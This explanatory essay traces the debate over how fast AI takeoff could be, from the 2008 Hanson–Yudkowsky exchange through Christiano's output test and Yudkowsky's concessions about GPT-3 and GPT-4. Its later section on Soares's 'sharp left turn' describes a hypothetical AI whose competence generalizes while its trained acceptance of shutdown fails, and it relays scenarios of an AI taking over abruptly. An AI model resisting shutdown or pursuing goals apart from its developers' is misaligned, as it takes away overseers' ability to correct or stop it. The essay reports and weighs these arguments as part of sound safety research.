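# How fast-takeoff proponents reinterpreted gradual language model progress

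## What abrupt takeoff meant before chatbots

*Takeoff* is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Since at least 2008, a small group of theorists, most prominently Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has expected an abrupt takeoff that breaks sharply from earlier progress. They also expected it to happen inside a single project, which would then outrun the rest of the world combined. Others, including the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, expected weaker systems to transform the world first. Both camps formed their views before capable chatbots existed. The AI that people now use every day improved in public, over several years and at several competing companies, and much of the later argument is about whether that history is evidence against an abrupt takeoff.

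*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander's summary of the dispute, points out that a gradual takeoff leaves time to test AIs slightly below human level and to get governments involved. If takeoff is sudden, researchers have to finish their safety work beforehand, without trial and error, and whoever builds the first AI to take off has sole control over what happens.

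### Language models and how developers train them

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and outputs a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. To write, the software picks a likely fragment, adds it to the text and runs the function again. Later in this debate, people were thinking of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020). GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, and it could translate, do basic arithmetic and write simple programs without being trained specifically for those tasks. ChatGPT, which put a model of this kind behind a chat window, came out in November 2022.

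Chatbot developers use both pretraining and reinforcement learning, starting with pretraining. They run the model over an enormous body of text, mostly written by people, and use gradient descent to adjust its parameters so that the true next fragment gets a higher probability. Formally, this lowers the average of −log p(next fragment | text so far). Pretraining is imitation learning, since the target is always something that somebody wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go and chess this way by playing against itself, with winning as the reward and no human games to copy. Because reinforcement learning favors whatever scores well, it can lead to methods that no person has ever used.

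### The 2008 debate

Yudkowsky and Hanson, who teaches economics at George Mason University, debated the matter in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. MIRI collected the posts in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help to improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools and led a skilled team that worked on this. In 1968 the team gave the first public demonstration of the mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But its tools did not make the team radically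 productive, even at improving those tools, and by the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed.

Hanson argued that a useful tool takes thousands of small insights, not just a few key ones, and that these usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He also listed conditions that would let one competitor pull far ahead. A lead would grow when quality depended on a few crucial choices, and shrink when rivals could learn what the leader was doing. He found it reassuring that farming and industry had spread through leaks of that sort.

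Yudkowsky accepted the list and added recursivity, his name for how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Natural selection produced better animals, but the animals hardly ever changed how natural selection works (sex was a rare exception). People invented writing and science with the same kind of brain that the first farmers had. In both cases, whatever made the improvements stayed nearly the same. An AI that could rewrite its own design would also improve its ability to make improvements, so each gain could make the next one easier. Yudkowsky regarded this process, recursive self-improvement, as a break with everything since the first replicating molecule.

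Hanson tried to derive a testable claim about history from this. If changes to the improver matter most, then the arrival of human culture should have raised growth rates far more than farming or industry did, and writing and science should have caused the next largest jumps. He found instead that humans, farming and industry had each raised growth by a broadly similar factor. Few early farmers could write, and their writing did little to improve farming. He added that a system able to change its own workings might lack the wisdom to change them usefully. Yudkowsky replied that it had never occurred to him to derive such a prediction, because the history looked much more complicated. Three transitions with disputed causes could hardly have settled the question. A similar exchange took place in 2021, when Yudkowsky was again asked what his theory implied about something measurable and answered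 that it implied rather little.

Yudkowsky came closest to mathematics in *Hard Takeoff* (2008). If something outside a system improves a quantity *y* at a constant rate *m*, then *y* = *mt*, a straight line. If *y* itself drives the improvement, then d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and *y* grows like compound interest, *y* = e^(*mt*). Yudkowsky expected a real AI's self-improvement to either peter out, as improvements failed to yield further improvements, or run away ("go FOOM"), rather than follow either curve. He thought growth at a pace that people could follow would need a law of diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he compared to flying through a keyhole.

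Readers objected in the comments. One noted that *m* can take any value, so the equation doesn't distinguish fast from slow. Another asked how Yudkowsky could dismiss a takeoff lasting months when he also held that nobody could calculate the trajectory. He answered that even without being able to plot an asteroid's course, one can estimate how small a gap it must pass through to hit the Earth. That is a fair point, but it assumes that the human timescale is a small target, which the mathematics doesn't show. For example, the solution to d*y*/d*t* = 0.1*y*², with time in years and *y* starting at 1, is *y* = 1/(1 − 0.1*t*), which reaches infinity at year ten. Yet the first doubling takes five years and the second takes two and a half, with no jump anywhere along the curve.

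Yudkowsky had other reasons to expect an abrupt change. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, and he saw the large difference in their abilities as evidence for a criticality threshold, a level of ability past which progress feeds itself or generalizes in a new way. In 2008 he said that the comparison only "lightly" suggested such a threshold. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, another post from the debate, he guessed that one development had led to another in the human line, with modeling other minds leading to better models of one's own. He also believed that computer hardware was far ahead of AI theory, so whoever got the theory right would have a great deal of unused computing power available.

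### Christiano's test

Hanson expected the first human-level machines to be scanned human brains running as software. Machine learning advanced much faster than brain scanning, and Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, restated Hanson's side of the argument in a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds. He wanted a definition that people could check, so he proposed calling a takeoff gradual if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. World output had been growing at a little over 3% a year, a rate at which it doubles in just over two decades. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

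Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff on the grounds that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, and that a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would change the world nearly as much. Someone would therefore build and profit from the worse version first. He thought the history of technology supported this, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. According to Alexander's summary, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

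Christiano also thought the usual word, "slow", was misleading. Given a fixed arrival date for superintelligence, an abrupt takeoff, in the sense of a discontinuity, means the world just before that date looks much like 2018. If takeoff is gradual, AI has by then been speeding up growth for years, so a "slow" takeoff means that AI matters sooner. Yudkowsky later called this framing disingenuous, because the date isn't fixed and people who expect a gradual takeoff also tend to expect superintelligence later, which delays the large effects. Both points seem right, since Christiano was comparing two worlds that reach superintelligence in the same year, while Yudkowsky was comparing the forecasts people actually held.

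A takeoff can pass the test and still be fast. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works through a case in which AI can replace people perfectly, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 100% to 300% of human output. Over the four years before that, AI output rises from about 1% to 100% of human output, and total output slightly more than doubles, counting ordinary human growth. This meets Christiano's condition, even though AI goes from about 1% of total output to three quarters of it in five years. The runaway equation from the last section also meets the condition, because *y* doubles between years two and six and first doubles within a single year between years eight and nine. It becomes infinite at year ten.

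### Yudkowsky's reply

In September 2021, Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay in a chat channel and debated it with him. Christiano had described his opponents as expecting economic growth to go from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky said this was nothing like his view. In the scenario he thought most likely, growth would stay at around 5% a year and then everybody would die within seconds, without any year of 3,000% growth.

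Part of Yudkowsky's reason was regulation. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, but getting permission to sell it took far longer, and laws also hindered building houses and moving workers across borders. A moderately clever AI would face the same obstacles, and only one clever enough to get around governments altogether would noticeably raise world output. Output would therefore look much the same until the very end, whether AI ability was rising gradually or about to jump. This weakens output as a test for telling the two views apart in advance. It is also convenient for Yudkowsky, because it removes the most obvious measurement that could have counted against him.

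His deeper objection was to the inference that because a slightly worse AI comes first, it will have nearly as much impact. An earlier system might contain 19 of the 20 necessary insights and still have nowhere near 95% of the ability. For example, nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He used nuclear physics to answer Christiano's remark that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. In a pile of uranium, the multiplication factor is the average number of new fissions that each fission sets off. Two nearly identical piles can have factors of 0.999 and 1.001. In the first, one fission leads to about a thousand in total and the reaction dies out. In the second, the reaction grows without limit and is nearly half a billion times as strong after 20,000 generations.

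Christiano called this kind of model bonkers and said he would love to bet against it. He saw no reason for AI to contribute almost nothing to research until it suddenly did all of it. He expected AI to double the productivity of the whole research effort at some point, counting every bottleneck, with the next doubling taking perhaps another six months and the one after that three. On this view, AI is about as fast as human researchers when it overtakes them, so its ability at that point doubles in about a year rather than in weeks.

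The uranium example proves that a tiny change in a cause can have an enormous effect. But the question for AI is mostly how long each generation lasts, and the example doesn't show that. Twenty thousand generations take twenty seconds if each lasts a millisecond, and more than sixteen centuries if each lasts a month.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about what the evolution of humans from chimpanzee-like ancestors implies for AI. Christiano argued that evolution hadn't been selecting apes for science or toolmaking, so a large, easy improvement could go unused for millions of years, whereas AI companies want useful systems and would make such an improvement at once. Alexander compares evolution to a firm that forgot to have a sales department. Its sales would leap the day it opened one, but firms that care about profit don't forget. Yudkowsky granted that people would aim at generality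 in a way that evolution had not. He replied that the human case still shows what is possible, because a fairly small change to a brain shaped by chimpanzee problems produced one that could work out nuclear engineering. Alexander was persuaded that the analogy should carry little weight. That seems about right for the question of timing, but the analogy is harder to dismiss as evidence that such leaps in ability can happen at all.

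### Speed, discontinuity and localization

Much of the confusion in these exchanges comes from conflating three claims about takeoff. Takeoff is fast if AI goes from human-level to vastly superhuman in a short time, discontinuous if ability or impact jumps away from the earlier trend, and localized if one project has the AI rather than a whole industry. Yudkowsky's standard picture had all three features, which made it easy to treat evidence about one as evidence about the others.

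Speed, discontinuity and localization don't always occur together. Yudkowsky understood Hanson to be projecting, from past transitions, an economy that would double every month or so, yet Hanson expected many firms to share the gains. Growth can also be fast without a discontinuity, as on a smooth curve that reaches infinity in ten years. Speed can produce localization with no break in the trend. A project six months ahead of its nearest rival is 64 times as capable if ability doubles every month, but only about 1.4 times as capable if it doubles every year. Even after a discontinuity, a leak can prevent localization if a rival copies the breakthrough before its inventor can use it.

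Whether progress is discontinuous also depends on what one plots. Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a minor paper, while its rise from 66 to 200, at the same growth rate, changes society completely. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, complained in 2018 that people who used the word "discontinuity" usually had his position wrong. He expected somebody to switch on a new kind of system that had a much steeper learning curve than existing ones and might pass the whole of human knowledge in an afternoon. The system's own learning curve would not need to jump, though Soares thought that AIs able to rewrite themselves probably would improve in leaps. Either way, anyone watching the best available AI would see a very large jump when the new system was switched on.

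People could use the word "takeoff" to mean different events. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, noted that the criteria for whether a takeoff had happened were generally ambiguous. It listed Christiano's output test alongside the philosopher Nick Bostrom's older categories, which are based only on clock time.

### What each side had said about the years before takeoff

By the end of 2021 the record on the run-up to takeoff looked like this. Several entries on Yudkowsky's side are blank.

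- On world output, Christiano expected a four-year doubling first, and thought a year of 10% growth before any catastrophe very likely. Yudkowsky expected output to stay near its trend, but said that his model did not forbid 10%.
- On investment, Christiano expected spending on AI research to grow from perhaps $10 billion a year into the trillions, with revenues on the same scale. Yudkowsky said that this sounded more or less ruled out on his model.
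- On programming assistants, where OpenAI had just released an early one named Codex, Christiano expected poor tools, then slightly better ones, with revenue starting below $10 million a year and doubling annually. Yudkowsky expected various jumps in ability over the years and some imitators outside OpenAI, but gave no sizes or dates. He would not have been entitled to much surprise, he said, at five years of stagnation or at a massive leap within two.
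- On AI doing AI research, Christiano expected automation to come by degrees, well before the end. Yudkowsky thought that AI doing *all* of it sounded like something from after the end of the world, and made no prediction about partial automation.
- On how AI would pass through the human range, Christiano expected slow progress on many tasks. Yudkowsky made no general prediction. He would be only mildly surprised, he said, if ten years on AI was a pretty big deal and nobody had yet built the world-ending kind.
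- On warning signs, Christiano asked whether the graphs that track a model's error as it grows would look different once it reached the core of general intelligence. Yudkowsky did not commit himself. The decisive system might show no big jump on existing tasks, he said, and scale much faster on tasks that few people were yet measuring.
- On who would be in front, Hanson expected many contributors and plenty of leaks. Yudkowsky expected a prototype somewhat off to the side of the main investment, though he could imagine the path running straight through the middle of it.

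## What proponents conceded about language models

Yudkowsky had forecast little about the years before takeoff, so progress in language models could contradict his forecasts on only a few points. He still admitted to several surprises between 2021 and 2025, mostly in conversation. He usually qualified these admissions immediately, which makes them easy to overstate.

### GPT-3 in 2021

In a late 2021 chat moderated by Soares, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky how far GPT-3's abilities favored Christiano's view over Yudkowsky's own. Yudkowsky answered that GPT-3 was some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, who had helped lead the work on it at OpenAI, and that Amodei's view seemed close to Christiano's. He credited Amodei with something like an advance prediction. But the evidence was too weak to convince Yudkowsky that simply extending the same design to 300 trillion parameters,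 about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3, and training it on 10 trillion samples would produce human-equivalent performance.

Ngo also asked Yudkowsky whether, between about 2008 and 2015, he had predicted what AI would be able to do before it reached AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can handle as wide a range of problems as people can). Yudkowsky couldn't think of much. He said that on his model he wasn't supposed to know such things, barring "a rare flash of predictability."

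Yudkowsky had long argued that a village idiot and Einstein, his markers for the two ends of the human range, are close together on any scale that also includes chimpanzees and superintelligence. He now thought the range was "a little broader" than he used to, because DeepMind's Go programs had taken a couple of years to get from professional strength to beating the world's best players. Even so, the time AI took to cross the range seemed to be getting shorter, with Go taking less time than chess. He said it would be "quite weird" to spend a long time alongside AIs that could hold humanlike conversations and run their own companies but were still not much good at science.

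Ngo thought this left Yudkowsky with an odd coincidence to explain. Even a village idiot has whatever core of general intelligence chimpanzees lack. Suppose that AI without this core could do research better than a village idiot but never as well as a top scientist. Its limits would then fall between the two, an interval Yudkowsky considered narrow. Yudkowsky replied that he suspected the limits lay below the village idiot, which Ngo called a strong prediction.

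Yudkowsky thought little of what GPT-3 did. He considered it well-read but shallow, and said that remixing sentences about economics had no more to do with scientific talent than a calculator's perfect arithmetic. In his view, a future model might hold its own in debate with an economics professor, but that wouldn't count as science either if it had picked up its arguments on the internet. Ngo found this position reasonable but pointed out that it made it harder to find a test on which they would disagree.

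### GPT-4 in 2023

Yudkowsky went further in a podcast interview at the end of March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. He had not believed that AI developers could reach AGI if they just "stack more layers", meaning build larger versions of the same kind of network. GPT-4 was more capable than he had expected that approach to produce, although OpenAI hadn't disclosed how it built the model, so size might not be the whole explanation. He also tried to correct for the next surprise in advance, because anyone who expects the next piece of news to shift their opinion in the same direction as the last one should change it now. So he declared himself ignorant and said he was "no longer willing to say that GPT-6 does not end the world."

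This concession about what language models might become made him more worried. It doesn't support a gradual takeoff, because a method that can reach superintelligence might still reach it abruptly.

The interviewer asked Yudkowsky whether the steady improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4 made him lean toward a slower, more incremental takeoff. Yudkowsky said he now expected "a bit more" that AI would linger near human ability, with strange results. He said GPT-4 was already "hanging out for longer in a weird, near-human space" than he had been visualizing. He added that in 2012 he would not have picked large language models as the way forward, and that they were more uncannily semi-human than he could have justified predicting then.

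Yudkowsky blamed his imagination for the mistake. An AI has to acquire its abilities in some order, so at some point it will have some and lack others. He had found it much easier to picture the endpoint, where the AI has them all, and had thought too little about the stage in between. In retrospect, he thought he had also been biased because it was very hard to predict when anything would happen.

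When the interviewer asked how his model of intelligence had changed, he said "Very little." He still expected runaway self-improvement to start no later than when AIs became better than people at building AI. When asked how long AIs would stay near human level, he shrugged, and he objected when the interviewer later took the shrug to mean "a while." He thought an AI no better than people at building AI might have to wait for the next giant training run, but one better than any human at programming might not stay near human level for long. He was pretty sure that a smart enough AI wouldn't need giant runs.

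Yudkowsky's diagnosis explains why he had written so little about partly developed minds, but not why he was wrong about stacking layers, which was a claim about what a particular method could do. His "quite weird" remark from 2021 is harder to judge. GPT-4 could hold a conversation but could not run a company, so the situation he had called weird had not yet occurred.

### A mind as an engine

GPT-4 did more to undermine an analogy that readers of the 2021 debate with Christiano had used to understand Yudkowsky's position. In the analogy, a steam locomotive missing one vital part moves only as fast as people can push it, perhaps one kilometer an hour. Once somebody fits the part, it accelerates to a hundred without ever cruising at twenty. An AI with 95% of what a mind needs would likewise supply none of the power, much like the system in Yudkowsky's own example that has 19 of the 20 necessary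 insights.

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* states the strictest form of the idea, that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between, and that systems without it have no truly transformative abilities. The author adds that the post does not represent Yudkowsky's or Soares's views. The locomotive image also comes from someone else, so neither of them has to defend every detail of it.

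One critic of the comparison pointed out that real steam engines pumped water long before anyone built one that could move its own weight, even though the early ones lacked key insights and wasted most of their fuel. A defender answered that the first atomic bombs were crude next to later ones but still had an enormous impact, because a prototype's impact depends on the physics and not on a general rule that prototypes are weak.

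Neither analogy can settle what kind of machine a mind is, and GPT-4 is better evidence than either. It wrote programs and answered questions across most academic subjects while lacking abilities that nearly every working adult has. That seems to rule out the view that an incomplete mind can do nothing of general use. GPT-4 did not refute the view that such a mind can do many useful things but can't invent new science or improve itself without people.

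The locomotive comparison also leaves out the people. In the 2021 exchange, Ngo argued that humans would do whatever AIs couldn't, which should smooth out most thresholds in AI's impact. Similarly, a locomotive with a missing part could still cruise at twenty if the crew could do that part's job by hand. Yudkowsky's own model also included industries where humans did most of the work and AI did one thing. He used it to explain why he expected little effect on world output before AGI, assuming that business owners would keep the gains and not try anything more ambitious.

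### The distance to Einstein, in 2025

In 2025, a user on X wrote that the biggest lesson of the previous few years was that the chart with a tiny gap between village idiot and Einstein was completely wrong. The chart goes back to a 2008 post by Yudkowsky, who agreed that he had underestimated the gap, "at least partially out of youthful idealism."

He then listed points in his own favor. The distance was less than 7% of AI's 75-year journey, or about five years. AI had arguably reached the village-idiot level only with GPT-4o or o1, which OpenAI released in 2024. He had also won a bet on the subject, apparently his bet with Christiano about AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad.

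Readers disagreed about what Yudkowsky had conceded, because the chart can mean either that the differences between people are tiny compared with what is possible above them, or that AI will pass through the human range quickly. Yudkowsky later clarified that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein", and that he had not been talking about how much intelligence is possible above Einstein's level.

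This goes beyond both earlier concessions. He had admitted that the interval was a little broader than he used to think, and he had admitted a failure to visualize. Now he admitted that he had been wrong about time. The error is smaller if time in the human range is counted from 2024, because that excludes the years of GPT-3 and the original GPT-4. But a 2024 start fits poorly with his 2023 remark that GPT-4 was already lingering in a near-human space, though "near-human" could mean slightly below human.

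Soares's position is harder to determine. He and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. *IABIED* (2025), a blogger's review of the book, says they "used to argue" in terms of "a pretty sudden foom." That is the reviewer's impression of how their case has changed, and they may still believe the claim even if they rely on it less in public.

### Who admitted what

Yudkowsky has admitted that he did not expect AI to advance through language models. In the 2023 interview, he said he had expected AI to contain several specialized systems, comparable to the brain's visual cortex, but that scaling up a single plain network had worked first. He did not find this comforting; he said that simpler programs have more opaque contents, so people understand less about what the AI is doing.

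He has also admitted, with more reservations, that an AI can be partly general and stay that way for years. The interview and the exchange on X both support this.

He has not said that abrupt takeoff itself became less likely. He came closest in 2023, when he answered a direct question about slower takeoffs with "a bit more", but he was referring to how long AI would stay near human level before takeoff. He gave no probability before or after, so it is impossible to tell how much his view changed.

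Soares made none of these statements, and co-writing a book with Yudkowsky doesn't mean he agrees with them. The scenario he described in 2018, in which somebody switches on a new kind of system with a much steeper learning curve, is also compatible with older systems staying near human level for years. Steven Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI, so he had even less reason to concede anything.

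Whether the admission about partly general AI should have led Yudkowsky to doubt abrupt takeoff depends on why he had expected AI to spend little time near human level. His own explanation, that he never pictured that stage, is the more convenient one because it leaves his theory of what comes afterward intact. But if the theory itself implied a short stay, the long one is evidence against the theory, including what it implies about the jump beyond human ability. His explanation looks incomplete because in the 2021 conversation he said he expected AI to pass through human level quickly, since the time this took had been getting shorter from one game to the next.

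### Scoring the 2008 debate

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 essay, compares how well Yudkowsky's and Hanson's predictions held up. The author went through the roughly 700-page book of their debate, which also contains a 2011 in-person debate and later summaries by both men, and used only this book to avoid picking unusually good or bad predictions. The author considered only questions on which the following fifteen years had brought strong evidence, and asked which man's view would have made someone who believed it more surprised by what happened.

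| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict in the essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI arrive before scanned human brains? | Yes | Probably not, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, weakly |
| Can AIs easily trade what they have learned? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Do improvements to one AI help others much? | No | Yes | Hanson |
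| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Can the right design do without most human knowledge? | Yes | No | Too unclear to call |
| Will a handful of insights be enough? | Yes, perhaps ten | No, thousands of small ones | Leans toward Hanson |

The verdict on computing power bears most directly on takeoff. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even one from 1996. According to the essay, modern AI instead took off when researchers ran old methods on much more hardware. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that started the boom, succeeded because graphics chips let its makers train a far bigger network. In a comment, the essay's author added that the computing power per training run grew more than 10,000-fold between 2012 and 2020. By one OpenAI estimate, better algorithms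 had meanwhile cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 44. If AI needs that much hardware, a small team in a basement can't overtake the world overnight without first getting a great many chips.

Some readers thought this understated the importance of algorithms. One argued that researchers in 2008 would have got further with the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, than with a shipment of modern chips. Another pointed out that a good language model, once trained, can run on a laptop.

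The verdicts on sharing drew more objections. Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 that if two AIs each formed its own concept of an apple, their thoughts would in effect be in different languages. But according to the essay, engineers now attach language models to vision models and can even merge two networks by averaging their parameters. Commenters replied that averaging works only when the networks share a starting point and early training, and that companies mostly train new models from scratch.

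They also disputed what counts as an improvement. An improved transformer helps nearly everyone in the field, and Hanson had counted on this kind of spread. But one reader thought Yudkowsky had meant improvements that an AI makes to its own learned way of thinking, which hardly transfer between language models. That is a reasonable reading of the 2008 text, and it means the forecast was mostly untested in 2023, because human engineers were still making most of the improvements, which spread across the field.

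*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* finds that Hanson did a little better overall, but says that other weightings could give anything from a tie to a clear win for him.

### One simple method

Yudkowsky's defenders think this misses the main development. Hanson admired Cyc because he thought AIs learned slowly when they lacked knowledge, so people would first have to write down a great deal of it by hand. Instead, a generic program short enough to write in a few dozen lines learned one specialty after another as its makers gave it more data and computing power. The defenders therefore think the world of deep learning looks like Yudkowsky's and hardly like Hanson's.

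Yudkowsky made the same argument to Ngo. He recalled telling Hanson that people have a visual cortex but no car-design cortex, yet they can still design cars. In his view, GPT-3 then turned out to be simpler and more general than even he had argued, which put reality "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer". If he is right, his admission about specialized systems doesn't support Hanson's view, because his mistake was to expect something too close to it.

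The essay's author searched the book for "car" and "cortex" and couldn't find the argument. Yudkowsky did write there that an AI able to replace a human in biology research could also learn many other jobs. The author gave Yudkowsky no credit for this because it predicts only that the AI would be broad, and a broad AI need not be simple. This seems fair to the written record. But the book does include Hanson's praise for hand-coded knowledge, which counts against Hanson whether or not Yudkowsky predicted the alternative.

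One commenter on the essay thought Yudkowsky was right about short timelines and very general designs, and Hanson was right about the importance of computing power, huge investment and large projects that sell their output to the world. That seems about right. General designs favor a fast takeoff because an improvement to one system can raise its ability in many fields at once. But large projects selling similar products have rivals close behind them, which makes a localized takeoff less likely.

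## The sharp left turn argument

Soares has an argument for abrupt takeoff that relies on the generality of AI and doesn't require it to improve itself. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicted that some team's AI would one day start to work well in domains far outside its training, while the good conduct it had learned in training would fail to carry over. He called this the sharp left turn. The jump in ability is the part of the prediction that concerns takeoff. Soares thinks the jump would be so dangerous because alignment, or getting an AI to pursue what its developers intend, would fail to keep up.

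### Competence as an attractor

Soares expects the AI to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough that it could threaten the whole world more or less by itself. Nobody would need to train it for its most impressive feats, just as people landed on the Moon without natural selection for rocket engineering.

Soares expects this because he thinks competence is an attractor, a state that many different starting points lead to. He argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, because those lessons share a simple logical structure. He compares this to arithmetic. There are endless facts about what happens when four people pool their bags of apples and two people divide them, but a few laws cover them all, and anyone who has learned the laws can do sums they have never seen.

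The attractor doesn't determine what the AI uses its competence for. The same knowledge of chemistry can be used to cure people or to poison them. Yudkowsky argued similarly in 2022 that training corrects false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, but nothing corrects a goal that produces good behavior in training and bad behavior elsewhere. So Soares sees no comparable force pulling an AI's goals toward the ones its developers want.

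Soares also argues that greater competence will undo some of the good behavior produced by training. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the AI keeps running, so a system that is good at achieving its goals will tend to find reasons to avoid shutdown. Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains its AI in video games and simulations. The AI lets designated characters remove it from a game, doesn't strip-mine in Minecraft, and answers moral dilemmas as well as it answers any other question. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. After the sharp left turn, the AI's training against wishful thinking still works, because accurate beliefs are useful everywhere, but its training to accept shutdown fails.

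According to *Sharp Left Turn*, a later review of Soares's post, many readers miss these mechanisms and think he is only observing that AI abilities have so far generalized better than alignment. The mechanisms make the argument more specific, but they don't explain why the turn should be sharp. Different kinds of training could converge on general competence slowly, over many years. Soares relies mostly on the history of our own species to argue that the turn would be sharp.

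### Apes, humans and genetic fitness

Inclusive genetic fitness is, roughly, how well an organism spreads its genes, counting the copies its relatives carry. In Soares's analogy, natural selection trained our ape ancestors on this measure alone. It could not make them care about genetic fitness, because they could not understand the concept, but it gave them hunger and a sex drive. In the environment where they lived, these drives spread their genes quite well, so anyone who judged the apes by their behavior would have found them well aligned with genetic fitness.

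Humans can work out which behavior would spread their genes, but that didn't become their reason for eating and having sex. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food. Their abilities generalized to new situations, while the connection between their drives and genetic fitness weakened. Soares adds that human abilities broke sharply from the earlier trend. With machines, people can fly far faster and higher than any other animal and carry far more weight.

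*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) summarizes the main objections to the lesson about goals. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace have argued that humans haven't strayed so far from genetic fitness, since most people still want children and their descendants might one day settle other planets. Beren Millidge argues that alignment should generalize *further* than ability, because it is usually easier to know what people want than how to achieve it. For example, someone with no idea how to make a super-plague can still be firmly against making one. Byrnes replies that this works only if the AI's motivation to respect people's wishes survives everything it later learns, which Soares doubts.

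How fast the change seems in the analogy with human evolution depends on the timescale. People 100,000 years ago had roughly the same brains as people today, so it took about 5,000 generations to get from that brain to the Moon landing. That is very short for natural selection, which had little time to change the brain further, but very long compared with a human lifetime. The analogy alone can't show whether the equivalent period for an AI would be an afternoon or several decades, and Soares gives no figure.

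### No self-improvement required

Yudkowsky's 2008 case for abrupt takeoff was mainly about recursive self-improvement. Soares explicitly distinguishes the sharp left turn from self-improvement, which he considers one way it could happen. Humans, he argues, became far more capable than every other animal without understanding or controlling their own minds well enough to redesign them. He has in mind "intelligence that is general enough to be dangerous", which humans have and chimpanzees don't.

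Proponents therefore have two separate routes to an abrupt takeoff. If AI helped little with AI research, that would count against runaway self-improvement but barely weaken the case for a sharp left turn. Runaway self-improvement could also happen without a sharp left turn, since AI could greatly accelerate research even if each new model were only somewhat more general than the last.

### Pope's objection

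In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) attributes the human leap to culture, an explanation that would make the leap irrelevant to AI. In most species, everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Only its genes survive, and natural selection changes those slightly with each generation. Human culture let each generation pass on part of what it had learned.

Pope estimates how much learning had been wasted. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Even if culture keeps only one part in 10,000, that is equivalent to about 120,000 updates per generation, so Pope puts culture at roughly 100,000 times the speed of biological evolution. The comparison is very rough because it treats one brain update as equal to a whole round of selection, though Pope thinks the brain update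 is probably worth more. If his estimate were 100 times too high, culture would still be about a thousand times faster.

He sees no comparable waste in AI. Gradient descent stores what it learns directly in the parameters of one large model. Developers train each new model from scratch, but with far more computing power each time. If every model uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used only about 11% as much as the newest (1/10 + 1/100 + … = 1/9), so recovering all of that work would not cause a leap.

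Researchers have tried training at two levels, with an outer process that adjusts an inner learner, which is closer to how evolution works. Pope cites one such method that spent 10 to 40 times as much computing power on the inner level as on the outer. Later work got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner-level computing. Pope compares the worry that AI will repeat the human leap to expecting new cars to explode because an earlier carmaker used landmines as hubcaps. He argues that to repeat it, developers would have to give the inner learner about a billion times more computing power than the outer process and then leave it unsupervised.

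Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, either through AIs contributing to AI research or through AIs seeking out their own new training data. In the first case, progress could speed up sharply around the time AIs contribute more than people do. He expects both routes to be less abrupt than the leap in human capabilities, because neither would suddenly introduce a learning process thousands of times faster than the previous one.

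### Did culture recover lost learning?

Critics reply that Pope misdescribes cultural evolution. Many animals already used teaching and imitation to pass on some of what they had learned. Monkeys even have mirror neurons, which fire both when the animal acts and when it sees another perform the same action. These make up about 10% of the neurons in two regions of the monkey cortex. If passing on knowledge was so valuable and animals already had some of the means to do it, it is odd that they went so long without doing more of it. Perhaps something else changed first, such as the use of fire or symbolic language, and made it worthwhile to pass on more.

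On another account, culture is a second evolutionary process, in which people copy ideas from one another. It would have grown rapidly once each person passed an idea on, on average, to more than one new person. The same mathematics describes the chain reaction in Yudkowsky's uranium pile. Such a threshold would make a sudden change more likely, perhaps also among AIs that exchange ideas, but nobody knows whether human culture began this way.

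A defender of Pope can answer that animals pass on far less through imitation than people do through speech, and that the skills animals copy hardly improve from one generation to the next. This preserves much of his explanation, but it is then not enough for him to show that AI training doesn't discard what was learned, because there could still be a leap when AIs start building on one another's discoveries.

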